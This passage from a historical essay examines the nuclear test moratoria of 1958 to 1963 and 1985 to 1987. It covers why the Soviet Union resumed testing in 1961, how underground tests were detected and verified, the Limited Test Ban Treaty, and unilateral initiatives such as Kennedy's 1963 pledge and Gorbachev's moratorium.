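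The Soviet Union chose to keep its moratorium after the first French nuclear explosion. Clemens and Griffiths mention new Soviet proposals for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Africa, and protests that they call perfunctory. France mattered more in the negotiations over a permanent ban. The Soviet side was very reluctant to include anything in the treaty that might oblige other countries, except France. In April 1961, more than a year after that explosion, Khrushchev told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that agreement was unlikely because the French were determined to keep testing. He still did not treat French testing as grounds for ending the moratorium.

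### Each side waits for the other

For a few weeks in 1960 a treaty looked possible. In March the Soviet Union offered to ban all tests except small underground ones, if all sides also suspended the small ones for four or five years. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, accepted such a pause in principle. Then on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the Paris summit, where the leaders might have settled the rest, collapsed. The negotiators narrowed some differences that summer, but in August American officials began to warn that they would have to consider testing again if the talks made no progress.

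As a candidate, John F. Kennedy had promised Eisenhower in writing to carry out in good faith any moratorium that Eisenhower extended beyond his own term. Two days after the election, Robert Wilson, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave a speech on "the need for the early resumption" of underground testing. The Pentagon and the weapons laboratories also wanted an early resumption.

The best argument for resuming tests was that Moscow might be cheating. In April 1961 the American intelligence agencies judged this unlikely, because the political consequences of exposure had probably deterred the Soviet government from any kind of test. In May Robert Komer, a member of the National Security Council staff, wrote that the United States would not gain very much from its own tests, and that the real danger was "a growing risk of Soviet clandestine testing" the longer it held back. The April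 assessment did not answer this argument, because Komer was concerned with what the Soviet Union might do later.

The Soviet position was also hardening. On 21 March Moscow withdrew its agreement to a single administrator for the inspection body and demanded a board of three, each with a veto. The United States and Britain offered concessions in April, including fewer control posts on Soviet soil and a longer pause in small underground tests. At the Vienna summit on 3 and 4 June, Khrushchev renewed his threat to cut off Western access to West Berlin, and his government argued that inspecting a test ban without general disarmament would amount to espionage. On 12 June the Soviet delegation in Geneva told the West to accept its terms or merge the talks into wider ones on complete disarmament.

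After returning home, Kennedy told congressional leaders on 6 June that the question was "how to break it off so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible". Secretary of State Dean Rusk suggested immediately proposing a ban on atmospheric and underwater tests, so that Moscow would have to reject a reasonable offer. He also thought that if the United States resumed testing, it should answer every question with "no comment". That would have been difficult to reconcile with Eisenhower's promise of advance notice, the only American commitment still in force.

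Khrushchev also prepared his case for resuming tests. On 21 June he vowed to resume immediately if the West did, and on 7 July Moscow accused the United States of looking for an excuse to test. At the end of July Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recommended that the United States start preparing to test. Both governments had by then lost interest in the moratorium, but each could gain by waiting for the other to end it.

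The Soviet Union was the first to resume testing. The Soviet news agency TASS announced the decision on 30 August 1961 and, in Clemens and Griffiths' summary, blamed pressures created by imperialist countries. The White House had expected the move and promptly condemned it. The first Soviet test followed on 1 September. On 3 September Kennedy and Macmillan proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, much as Rusk had suggested in June. The Soviet Union rejected it six days later because it would have allowed underground tests. The United States began an underground series, Nougat, on 15 September. At the end of that month General Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended testing in the atmosphere as well, according to a document list by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Kennedy did not resume atmospheric tests until the following April.

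### How long had Moscow been preparing?

The Nuclear Weapon Archive website describes the Soviet series as the largest in history by explosive yield. Moscow was preparing a 50-megaton bomb within weeks of the announcement. Burr and Montford put the combined number of American and Soviet tests in 1961 and 1962 at more than 200.

The Soviet Union held its first test two days after announcing that it would resume testing. The United States followed two weeks later with the first test of its Nougat series, but McDonnell cites historians who found the series of little scientific use because the Americans had put it together at short notice with poor instruments. The contrast suggests that the Soviet Union had started preparing much earlier, since a government can hardly improvise a program as large as the Soviet one.

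It is harder to say how much earlier. Khrushchev's own figure of a year would mean that work began around September 1960, before both Kennedy's election and the Vienna summit. But he gave that figure in 1958 to discredit the American offer, and in September of that year the Soviet Union began a new test series only six months after finishing the last. At that pace, it could have started preparing in March 1961, or possibly later if the bombs and test sites were already in good condition. Preparation alone would not prove that the Soviet Union had decided to break its pledge either, since a government that expects its rival to resume testing has good reason to be ready.

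Even so, the Soviet return to testing fits the definition of a breakout very well. The Soviet government repeated its condition on 21 June, abandoned it ten weeks later, and almost certainly did some of the preparation for the tests in between.

### Did the stated trigger end the moratorium?

The four main promises produced four different results.

| Promise | Trigger or end date | Did it occur? | What followed |
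|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet decree, March 1958 | Other powers go on testing | Yes, from April 1958 | Soviet tests resumed after five months |
| American offer, August 1958 | The Soviet Union resumes testing | Yes, in November 1958 | The United States continued its halt |
| American extension, August 1959 | Expires on 31 December 1959 | Yes | No ordinary American tests for another 20 months |
| Soviet pledge, August 1959 | Western powers resume testing | Not openly, unless France counts | Soviet tests resumed in September 1961 |

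Only the first promise ended according to its text, after its trigger had occurred. The United States was twice free to test under its own terms and declined both times. The Soviet Union left the moratorium in 1961 for reasons other than its stated trigger, which had not occurred, at least on the interpretation Moscow itself had followed for eighteen months.

The French tests probably gave the Soviet government a respectable argument for something it wanted to do anyway. Of the possible justifications, they come closest to meeting the Soviet condition for resuming tests. If "Western Powers" includes France and "resume" is read loosely, it could be argued that the Soviet Union had been free to test since the first French explosion in February 1960. But if French testing had been the reason, Moscow should have reacted to that explosion, or at least threatened to react to the next, rather than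 waiting as long as it did.

Military need is a more convincing reason. The Soviet government had complained in October 1958 that it had set off fewer explosions than the United States and Britain, so a halt kept it behind. Burr and Montford report that the Soviet military pressed Khrushchev to break the moratorium, and they quote his later admission that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Khrushchev told Lippmann that the Soviet Union had never tested underground because in a war it would use its biggest weapons, and the 1961 series was notable for its very large bombs. But the Soviet Union was also behind when it proposed the halt in 1958. Military need explains why Moscow wanted to test and what it tested, but not why the political damage seemed acceptable in August 1961 and not a year earlier.

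The Berlin crisis helps explain why the Soviet Union resumed testing when it did. Clemens and Griffiths describe the 50-megaton bomb as a show of strength over Berlin, and a government that wants to frighten its opponents loses less from looking dangerous. But Berlin cannot have been enough on its own. Khrushchev first demanded an end to the occupation of the city on 10 November 1958, one week after the last Soviet test of that year, so the crisis and the moratorium began together and coexisted for almost three years. The difference in 1961 was that the crisis had intensified. The date on which Khrushchev committed himself to the new series would be the decisive evidence. If he did so before the Vienna summit, Berlin probably provided the occasion for a decision made on military grounds, but if he did so afterward, it may well have been the cause.

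The failure of the test-ban talks, sometimes blamed for the end of the moratorium, was at least as much a result of the Soviet change of course as a reason for it. The Soviet pledge of 1959 did not depend on the talks, and in the spring of 1961 Moscow was adding demands while the West was making concessions. The breakdown did remove one Soviet motive for restraint, because a halt with no prospect of a treaty had little to offer a country that was behind in the arms race.

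The Americans worried more about cheating, but the Soviet Union left the moratorium first. American suspicion could still have contributed indirectly. The more loudly officials in Washington argued that the Soviets might be testing in secret, the more reason Soviet leaders had to expect American tests. Khrushchev may have broken his pledge because he thought the United States was about to resume testing and so release him from it. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If he expected an American test soon, he could have waited for it. Kennedy would then have taken the blame, and the Soviet Union would have been free to test under the terms of its own pledge. Khrushchev's decision not to wait suggests that he put a high value on testing at once.

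The Soviet Union most likely resumed testing because it wanted better and larger weapons, no longer expected a useful treaty, and thought that frightening the West during the Berlin crisis was worth the bad publicity.

### McDonnell's three factors

McDonnell explains the moratorium by the same three factors as his other cases: relative advantage, time horizons and the ease of cheating. By his account, none of them prevented a halt in 1958, but by the summer of 1961 all three weighed against continuing it. Washington feared that secret Soviet tests would shift the balance, the leaders of both countries had begun to put short-term advantage first, and the data from Hardtack II had made cheating look easy.

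This account explains well why the United States wanted to leave the moratorium, but the Soviet Union resumed testing first. McDonnell's questions about cheating and time horizons concern what American officials believed, and he judges the balance of advantage from an American perspective. He acknowledges this focus and justifies it by his intended readers, American policymakers. Most of his primary evidence comes from American records. For Soviet motives he has little beyond public statements and what Khrushchev said to Americans, and he finds it "puzzling" that Moscow proposed the halt at all. Because his theory cannot explain why the Soviet Union stopped testing, we should not have much confidence in its explanation of why testing resumed.

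The timing also fits McDonnell's explanation poorly. The discouraging data arrived in January 1959, and Dillon announced the turn to propaganda a month later. Two of McDonnell's three factors were therefore working against the halt within about three months of its start, yet it lasted until September 1961. McDonnell could reply that such factors make a collapse more likely without determining its date. But the record also suggests that the contest over blame, which he counts as a short-term distraction from cooperation, helped prolong the halt. Neither government wanted the world to see it test first, and for two and a half years that concern restrained them more than their promises did.

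He is unclear about who stood to gain from a halt. In one place he writes that American experts had no consensus on the question, and in another that the United States stood to gain more because it was ahead. If the second statement is right, the unequal gain should have made the moratorium harder to start. He also treats the halt as a matter for the two superpowers, with Britain as a junior partner, and gives the French tests no part in its history. Those tests probably did not cause the collapse, but France had never promised to stop testing, and any account of conditional promises has to address a country in that position.

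Leaving the moratorium hurt the Soviet Union in later negotiations. In November 1961 it proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with a moratorium on underground tests until the parties could agree on controls. This resembled the arrangement Eisenhower and Macmillan had been willing to consider in March 1960. According to Clemens and Griffiths, the United States and Britain now refused because they would no longer accept a voluntary halt that the Soviet Union could break at will.

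## Checking whether a rival has kept its side: test detection, 1957 to 1963

In November 1961 Moscow proposed a halt to underground testing, but the West might never have noticed if the Soviet Union had broken it. A lapse condition protects a party only if its trigger is verifiable, meaning the party can find out whether the trigger has occurred, reliably enough and soon enough to respond.

Checking a suspected test involves three tasks. *Detection* means noticing that something happened. *Identification* means establishing that it was a forbidden test rather than, say, an earthquake. *Proof* means convincing others, including governments that distrust the accuser. A seismograph may detect a tremor in Central Asia without showing what caused it, and an intelligence service may know the cause but be unable to reveal how it knows.

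All three tasks are fairly easy for large tests in the atmosphere. The explosion sends a pressure wave through the air, and its radioactive debris drifts across borders, where other countries can collect and analyze it. When the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion almost at once, according to Burr and Montford. Analysts put its yield at about 150 kilotons before they had data from any other instruments. Underground tests are harder to identify because often the only detectable sign is a tremor, which could also come from an earthquake.

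### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Analysts first locate the source of a tremor. Explosions and earthquakes both send out fast pressure waves and slower shear waves. The time between the two arrivals at a station shows how far away the source is, and records from several stations give its location and rough depth. An event many kilometers down cannot be a test, because nobody can place a bomb that deep.

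The next clue is the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so every station should first record a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations record a push and others a pull. One clear pull is therefore good evidence of an earthquake. A push at every station is weaker evidence of an explosion, because the stations may all lie where an earthquake would also push. Analysts can also compare the strength of the shear and surface waves with that of the pressure wave. For an equally strong pressure wave, earthquakes tend to produce stronger shear and surface waves than explosions do.

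If an event is still unidentified after that, someone has to go there, look for signs of digging and drill for radioactive debris.

All these comparisons need a signal that stands out from the constant faint trembling of the ground. In a weak signal, the first motion may be lost even if later waves still show that something happened, so instruments can detect smaller explosions than they can identify. The scientist James Fisk described this gap to Kennedy's disarmament adviser in March 1961, in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*. He forecast that if American research succeeded over the next three years, the United States would have a 60 to 90 percent chance of detecting underground explosions of 1 to 2 kilotons in the Soviet Union and China, but only a small chance of identifying even large earthquakes as earthquakes.

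The Geneva experts of 1958 had been more optimistic. They studied air sampling as well as acoustic, seismic and electromagnetic methods. According to Burr and Montford, they concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to 1 kiloton and 90 percent of underground tests down to 5 kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or how the control organization would decide that a suspicious event needed an inspection.

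### From 5 kilotons to 20

Within months, the underground explosions of the Hardtack II series had undermined the estimate. McDonnell recounts that on 5 January 1959 Killian told Eisenhower the detection threshold was about 20 kilotons, not 5. Eisenhower concluded that a treaty would need either far more stations or an exemption for weapons of up to 20 kilotons.

The main problem was telling bombs from earthquakes, though Killian spoke of detectability. The Air Force office that tracked foreign nuclear programs had found that more earthquakes than expected produced signals like those of small bombs. Earthquakes are roughly ten times as common for each one-unit drop in magnitude, so if a bomb of a given yield produces a weaker signal than the experts had assumed, analysts have to pick it out from many more earthquakes.

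Soviet negotiators called the new data a diversion and refused to discuss it. Dulles had to admit that the American reversal would look to them like "a breach of faith". Part of the new estimate was also wrong. Burr and Montford explain that the Air Force had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes by a significant factor. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the figures, and some Air Force scientists had doubts as well. But the work was so secret that the United States could not prove its claim to the Soviet Union, and it took several years for a review to find the error.

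A second problem was *decoupling*, setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic signal. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and drives it outward. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas expands first, so the pressure on the walls drops. The walls flex and spring back instead of breaking, so much less energy goes into seismic waves.

In August 1958 Edward Teller, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that an underground test could be muffled, but Carson Mark of the Los Alamos laboratory disagreed. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation then worked out the theory, which survived severe scrutiny. In July 1959 George Kistiakowsky, Killian's successor as science adviser, told Eisenhower that this muffling, known as decoupling, could weaken a test's seismic signal by a factor of 200. A 100-kiloton test would then look like a half-kiloton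 one, and by the faulty count the Soviet Union had 1,715 seismic events of at least that size each year. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

Experts disagreed about whether anyone could dig such a hole. A 10-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic meters, the volume of a sphere 124 meters across. At the same ratio, a 100-kiloton test would need ten times that volume. Robert Bacher, the physicist who led the review, thought the idea impractical. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, wrote in December 1959 that it was much easier than people had thought. He also reported that Soviet scientists accepted the theory of decoupling in private but denied it in public sessions. A cavity would muffle the explosion, but the country would still have to remove and hide the rock, and Allen Dulles, the director of central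 intelligence, considered moving earth relatively easy to detect. Decoupling was therefore a better argument against relying on seismographs alone than against a comprehensive ban.

### How many inspections?

In February 1960 Eisenhower proposed banning underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, to limit the ban to what instruments could detect. American officials equated that magnitude with 19 or 20 kilotons. The three powers would jointly study how to detect smaller tests. Magnitude is easier to check than yield because seismographs measure it more directly, but a country could test a larger bomb under a magnitude limit by muffling the signal. The Soviet counteroffer in March also called for restraint below 4.75, which would have depended on trust.

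Inspectors would still need to visit the sites of some events above the threshold. In May 1960 American officials settled on inspecting 20 percent of the unidentified events, or about 20 a year, which implies around a hundred such events a year. If inspectors choose events at random and always find proof when they visit the site of a test, one secret test has a 20 percent chance of exposure, and a series of five has a 67 percent chance of at least one being exposed. With three inspections a year, the number Moscow offered that July, the chances are 3 and 14 percent. If inspectors find proof only half the time, the chances for a series of five fall to 41 percent with 20 inspections and 7 percent with three.

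Real inspectors could do better than choose at random, because they might learn from intelligence reports where to look. But Brown thought an on-site inspection had only a "very small" chance of success.

Neither side expected certainty. Khrushchev wrote to Eisenhower in May 1959 that the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect". Eisenhower, according to his acting secretary of state, wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". But the offers that Burr and Montford document show that the two sides disagreed widely about how many visits that required.

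| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | About 20 inspections a year | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | As few as 12 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Inspection in principle, number left open | None |

The United States wanted more inspections partly to improve the odds of detecting a secret test and partly because conservative senators, whose votes a treaty might need, insisted on an ironclad system. Some officials also wanted to open up Soviet society. At a White House meeting in January 1959, participants discussed the value of placing "qualified observers within the USSR".

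Khrushchev therefore had grounds to suspect that inspection would be used for more than detecting tests. In March 1963 he told the British ambassador that Western scientists were part of a plan to "introduce spies into the USSR", and that he "would add not a single one" to his offer. A few months earlier the KGB had caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had passed the West important information about Soviet strategic forces. An inspector visiting the site of a tremor might also learn about nearby military installations. Secrecy of this kind mattered more to the Soviet Union, which was the weaker side and had more such secrets left to lose than the United States.

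Sealed automatic seismographs, or "black boxes", offered a partial way around this problem because they could record tremors without anyone having to tour the country. The Soviet side suggested them as a substitute for manned stations, but Secretary of State Rusk did not believe the devices could tell tests from earthquakes on their own.

In early 1963 the two sides came close to agreeing on the number of inspections. Kennedy had authorized his negotiator to settle for five, two more than the highest Soviet offer. By then researchers had found that fewer Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for tests than the Air Force had estimated, so each inspection would have covered a larger share of the suspicious events. Burr and Montford nevertheless think that other problems would have blocked a treaty even with an agreed number. They seem right, because the sides had not settled what inspectors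 could do once they arrived, and Khrushchev saw the inspectors as the main danger.

### Suspicion without evidence

During the moratorium, the United States had no inspectors in the Soviet Union. In an April 1961 estimate, which the CIA (1961) later cited under the title "Possibility of Soviet Nuclear Testing During the Moratorium", US intelligence therefore judged secret Soviet tests unlikely mainly because exposure would damage the Soviet Union politically. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on that spring's discussions records that Allen Dulles could not rule out underground tests on technical grounds but doubted them because of the risk. The Air Force disagreed with him.

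The estimate implies that even a modest chance of exposure can deter cheating if exposure would seriously harm the cheater. But it relied on a judgment about Soviet motives, which is less reassuring than an instrument reading.

A year of full compliance builds almost no trust if the other side's instruments are too weak to detect most violations. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the Soviet Union held a secret test last year. If American instruments detect nine in ten such tests and found nothing, the official should lower the estimate to about 2 percent. If they detect only one in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 18 percent.

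Against this background, Komer warned the following month of a growing risk of secret Soviet tests. In *Memorandum From Robert W. Komer of the National Security Council Staff*, he conceded that intelligence could not show whether the Soviets were testing. But he concluded that "our worries will grow with time" because the Soviets' technical reasons for testing were growing, "just like ours", and they also had more time to learn how to hide a test.

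His reasoning about motives was sound. In September the intelligence agencies agreed that Soviet technical reasons for testing had increased over time, according to the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). But his argument leaves a rival no way to earn trust, because a Soviet government that kept its promise would look just like one that cheated without being caught, and each month of restraint would make it more suspect. An official in Moscow who knew of the secret American experiments could have made the same argument about the United States.

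Other officials drew a stronger conclusion from the uncertainty than Komer did. At a meeting on 24 May, scientists and defense officials felt that the United States had to go ahead with testing because "we don't know what others will do" (quoted in Burr and Montford). A panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky reported that summer that it could not tell whether the Soviets were testing secretly but saw no urgent need for American tests. Kennedy told the National Security Council in early August that the United States should "clearly resume testing fairly soon".

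The Berlin crisis also weighed on Kennedy, so fear of cheating was not the only cause of this shift. But that fear weakened American support for the moratorium without any proof that the Soviet Union had cheated. Even in September, when the Soviet Union was testing openly, the CIA could write only about what would follow "if" there had been secret tests.

### A ban on what others could see

In early 1959, John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to ban atmospheric tests and allow underground ones until the inspection problem was solved. John Foster Dulles objected that the Soviet Union would break off the talks and the United States would take all the blame. Eisenhower nevertheless offered an atmospheric ban that April. Khrushchev rejected it as "deceptive to the world" in a reply that McDonnell quotes, and turned down similar offers in 1961 and 1962.

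On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev proposed such a ban himself. When the Western negotiators in Moscow suggested safeguards against espionage so that a wider treaty could include inspections, he compared the negotiators to a cat promising not to eat the mice or the bacon in the room. About ten days later the three governments agreed on a text, which they signed on 5 August.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, outer space and under water. Underground tests remain legal if they do not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Each government checks the others with its own instruments, so the treaty needs no foreign inspectors. Tests in space were harder to observe than tests in the air, and American officials planned to watch for them with satellites.

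The treaty also has a lapse condition, which lets a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject endanger its supreme interests. The American negotiators wanted to name nuclear explosions as the trigger, but the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, refused, possibly because it would imply that Moscow was under pressure to stop China's nuclear program. The agreed wording lets each party judge whether the condition has been met. China held 23 atmospheric tests between 1964 and 1980, and France held 50 in the South Pacific, yet none of the three original parties resumed atmospheric testing. The United States kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to do so until 1993, which Burr and Montford estimate cost at least $1.6 billion.

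The parties could check compliance with the narrower ban, and it also led to cleaner air around the world. The two superpowers had conducted more than 550 atmospheric tests before the treaty. A study for two American health agencies tentatively estimated that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

The arms race continued underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the United States maintain an "aggressive" underground program. In 1971 the country tested a missile warhead of nearly five megatons beneath an Alaskan island. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010) also describes McNamara's view that an atmospheric ban would do less than a comprehensive one to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and would do nothing to make testing itself illegitimate. The nuclear powers could still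 test underground until the moratoria of the 1990s, though Washington and Moscow agreed to a limit of 150 kilotons in 1974.

The partial test ban was still better than the alternative available in July 1963, since Khrushchev had withdrawn every concession on inspections. Its drawback was largely political, because governments faced less public pressure to stop testing once tests no longer put fallout in the air.

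### Leaks that neither side wanted to publicize

Some underground tests accidentally leaked radioactive gas and particles, which is known as *venting*. The US and Soviet governments had signed the treaty without agreeing on what it meant by "radioactive debris". Moscow thought the term covered only particles, while Washington also included gases, according to the National Security Archive (2013).

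In January 1965 American collectors in the Far East picked up debris from a Soviet test. Rusk raised it with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and acknowledged that the leak might have been an accident. Dobrynin replied six days later that no debris had left the country. "Debris did clearly get outside the Soviet Union," Rusk answered. The United States could detect the leak and identify its source, but it could not use that evidence to make the Soviet government admit the leak.

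After two more Soviet leaks in late 1966, Dobrynin asked Washington to stop raising such incidents, since opponents could exploit them to undermine the treaty. The United States had leaks too. In December 1970 a test called Baneberry sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet into the air over Nevada, and Canada detected particles from it. When Dobrynin complained, an American official handed him a note about Soviet leaks that same month.

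In December 1971 a State Department official, Holsey Handyside, explained to a British diplomat how Washington responded to leaks from Soviet underground tests. It had counted six in the past year and protested only some of them, privately, to have a record for Congress, encourage better containment and answer Soviet propaganda. It also wanted to remind Moscow of the "gentlemen's agreement against publicizing venting incidents". This agreement, probably a habit rather than a formal deal, benefited both sides because publicity could turn people against all nuclear testing, including the underground tests both governments wanted to continue.

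This restraint kept minor or accidental breaches from threatening the treaty, much as a forgiving strategy keeps one error from starting a cycle of retaliation. But it gave Moscow little reason to contain its tests better. After Baneberry, the United States halted underground tests for six months and worked hard to prevent leaks. The Soviet Union spent little on containment, and one of its tests in fall 1973 released more detectable radioactive gas than any since 1966. The State Department's intelligence bureau proposed a strong message, but the deputy secretary approved only a routine protest. The US government did not publicly acknowledge its secret protests until May 1986, at the time of the Chernobyl accident.

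## Going first without a promise in return: 1963, 1985 and 1991

Eight weeks before the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, Kennedy (1963) announced in his *American University Commencement* speech that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He did not wait for Moscow to promise the same. His announcement was a *unilateral initiative*, a first step of restraint that a party takes without waiting for agreement, to invite others to match it.

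A party that takes a unilateral initiative risks holding back alone, in the hope that the other side will respond with a step of its own. Setting an entry condition avoids that risk, because the party waits for others before it holds back. The party taking an initiative also chooses the step itself, whereas a concession gives an opponent something it has demanded, usually to settle a dispute. An initiative can still carry a lapse condition, as Kennedy's did.

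### An arms race in reverse

Charles Osgood of the University of Illinois named his theory, usually known as GRIT, in *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960) and developed it in a book two years later. In October 1961, weeks after the test moratorium collapsed, he presented the idea to Tocsin, a student peace group at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he argued that the great powers already tended to respond to each other's moves, and that this habit could reduce arms as well as build them up.

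The magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six of the book's rules. A government should announce each step publicly in advance, present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite the other side to respond in some form. It should take steps in culture, science and trade as well as weapons, so that the opponent cannot predict the next one. It must be sincere. It should take larger risks only as the opponent reciprocates, but keep going for a considerable time even if the opponent does nothing. Osgood also wanted governments to carry out each step on schedule and make it easy to check.

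In *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, Bunn (2023) adds that a step should be large enough to notice but too small to endanger the country taking it. Osgood advised against demanding a specific step in return, because a tense opponent would probably think the demand excessive. If the opponent did something hostile, the government should respond firmly, but in a way that still allowed further progress.

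GRIT continues restraint through more unanswered rounds than tit-for-tat, which stops after one. This does more damage if the rival means to exploit it, but it may win over a rival that is only suspicious. In the first assurance game described earlier, a party should hold back if it is more than 50 percent sure that its rival will. Suppose B thinks there is a 40 percent chance that A is sincere and will therefore hold back. A then takes a step that a sincere government would take 80 percent of the time and a deceitful one 40 percent of the time. B should raise its estimate to 57 percent, which is high enough for B to hold back too.

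If a deceitful government would take the step only 10 percent of the time, B's estimate should rise to 84 percent, which would be enough even in the version where holding back alone is a disaster. But a step that a deceitful government would rarely take usually requires a sacrifice, and Osgood wanted the steps to be safe. His answer was to repeat them. Three of the weaker steps would also bring B to 84 percent, provided each is independent evidence. That assumption is generous, since a government willing to fake one step may well fake three.

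### Kennedy's promise and the Soviet response

Kennedy gave up little when he promised on 10 June 1963 not to test in the atmosphere. The United States had finished its 1962 atmospheric series and could keep testing underground, and the promise would lapse if any other state tested in the atmosphere. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued in April that the country needed to test "in all environments" to keep its lead, as Burr and Montford document.

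The Soviet Union responded quickly. It stopped jamming the Voice of America so that people could hear the speech, and Pravda and Izvestia printed it in full. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days the two governments had agreed on a direct line between Moscow and Washington, although Kennedy had mentioned that proposal in the speech. Khrushchev proposed an atmospheric test ban 22 days after the speech. On 26 July, according to the State Department, he told Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, that the speech was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt".

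Bunn also counts a Soviet pause in testing among the responses. But the Nuclear Weapon Archive dates that pause from 26 December 1962, more than five months before Kennedy spoke, so the Soviet Union did not need to stop testing to match his promise.

In the following months both sides announced modest troop withdrawals in Central Europe and cuts in military spending and the production of material for bombs. They consulted informally about each step but did not negotiate the details or verify the results. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

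The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this period the Kennedy experiment and thought it had succeeded too well. In passages quoted by Clinton St. Quarterly, he argues that the Soviet government reciprocated and then began to offer initiatives of its own. Washington had to respond or spoil the new mood, and it risked losing control of the process. By autumn the exchange had stalled, which Etzioni attributed to excessive public hopes, bitter objections from West Germany and the approaching election year. Osgood had concentrated on how to persuade a reluctant opponent, but in this case the United States lost interest after making the first move.

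Kennedy may not have been following Osgood at all. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* partly contradicts him, describing Kennedy as familiar with Osgood's book. Kennedy may have known the book and still planned no second step, in which case his 1963 initiative was more a single gesture that others built on than an experiment.

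### Gorbachev's nineteen months

In April 1985 the Soviet government offered to stop testing from 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, but reserved the right to cancel if the United States did not follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*. By 29 July Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, had made the first five months unconditional. In the statement that Safronchuk (1985) forwarded in *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative*, he promised to halt all nuclear explosions until 1 January 1986, and to continue the halt after that if the United States refrained from testing.

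Gorbachev offered more than Kennedy had, because his halt included underground tests. But the timing made the halt less of a sacrifice, as it had in 1958. Western experts dated the last Soviet test to 25 July, four days before the announcement, and a Los Angeles Times (1986) editorial noted that the Soviet Union had just completed an important series of tests.

The same day, the Reagan administration invited a Soviet team to measure an American test in Nevada with any instruments the team wanted to bring. A White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1985) called the offer "unconditional". Each government had made the first move it preferred, and neither took up the other's.

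Reagan first said he refused because the United States lagged behind in perfecting sophisticated weapons and had to catch up, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*. American analysts counted about 780 American tests since 1945, some 200 more than the Soviet total, though totals do not show whose newest weapons were further along. In December the White House gave other reasons in a statement also held by the Reagan Library (1985): the arsenal needed testing to stay safe and reliable, and better verification had to come first. Washington also still distrusted Moscow 24 years after the breakout of 1961, and the White House recalled that the Soviet Union had broken the last moratorium with "some 40 explosions over a period of several weeks".

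Gorbachev tried to meet the objection about verification by writing to Reagan on 5 December that American inspectors would be welcome if the United States joined the halt. Time reported that this persuaded Reagan to propose a meeting of experts, but he still refused to stop testing. In March 1986 the White House said that some testing would remain necessary for as long as the country relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack (Reagan Library, 1986). If the administration meant this, it would rather both sides kept testing than both stopped, so easing its mistrust of the Soviets would not have changed its position.

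Gorbachev kept extending the halt. In January 1986 he prolonged it to 31 March. He had said that the Soviet Union would refrain from testing until after the next American explosion, but it continued the halt even after the United States tested on 22 March, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The World* (1986). After another American test on 10 April, Moscow declared itself "free from the unilateral commitment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ends 8-Month Moratorium*. The Soviet Union still did not test. After a further extension expired on 6 August, Gorbachev extended the halt to 1 January 1987, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986).

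In a secret memorandum of 8 December 1986, five senior officials, including the defense minister and Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador in Washington, proposed to the Communist Party's Central Committee that the Soviet Union resume testing. In the Wilson Center's translation, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), they count 23 American tests during the moratorium and warn that continuing the halt might harm Soviet security. They also recommend keeping the number of tests in 1987 close to the earlier level to preserve the political gains from the halt.

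The officials suggested announcing that the Soviet Union would resume testing only after the first American test of 1987. Washington had said repeatedly that it would go on testing, so an American test was almost certain. Western media carried their fullest analysis at the end of the week, so the memorandum recommended making the announcement on 11 or 18 December, both Thursdays. The government made it on the 18th, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Will End Freeze on Nuclear Arms Tests* (1986).

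The United States tested in early February, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February 1987 with an underground explosion of less than 20 kilotons. "The button which controls our test ranges is over there in Washington", a Soviet general, Gely Batenin, told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Test Not Part of Series* (1987). He was partly right, since an American halt would probably have kept the Soviet Union from testing. But Soviet officials had prepared their decision to test two months before the American test.

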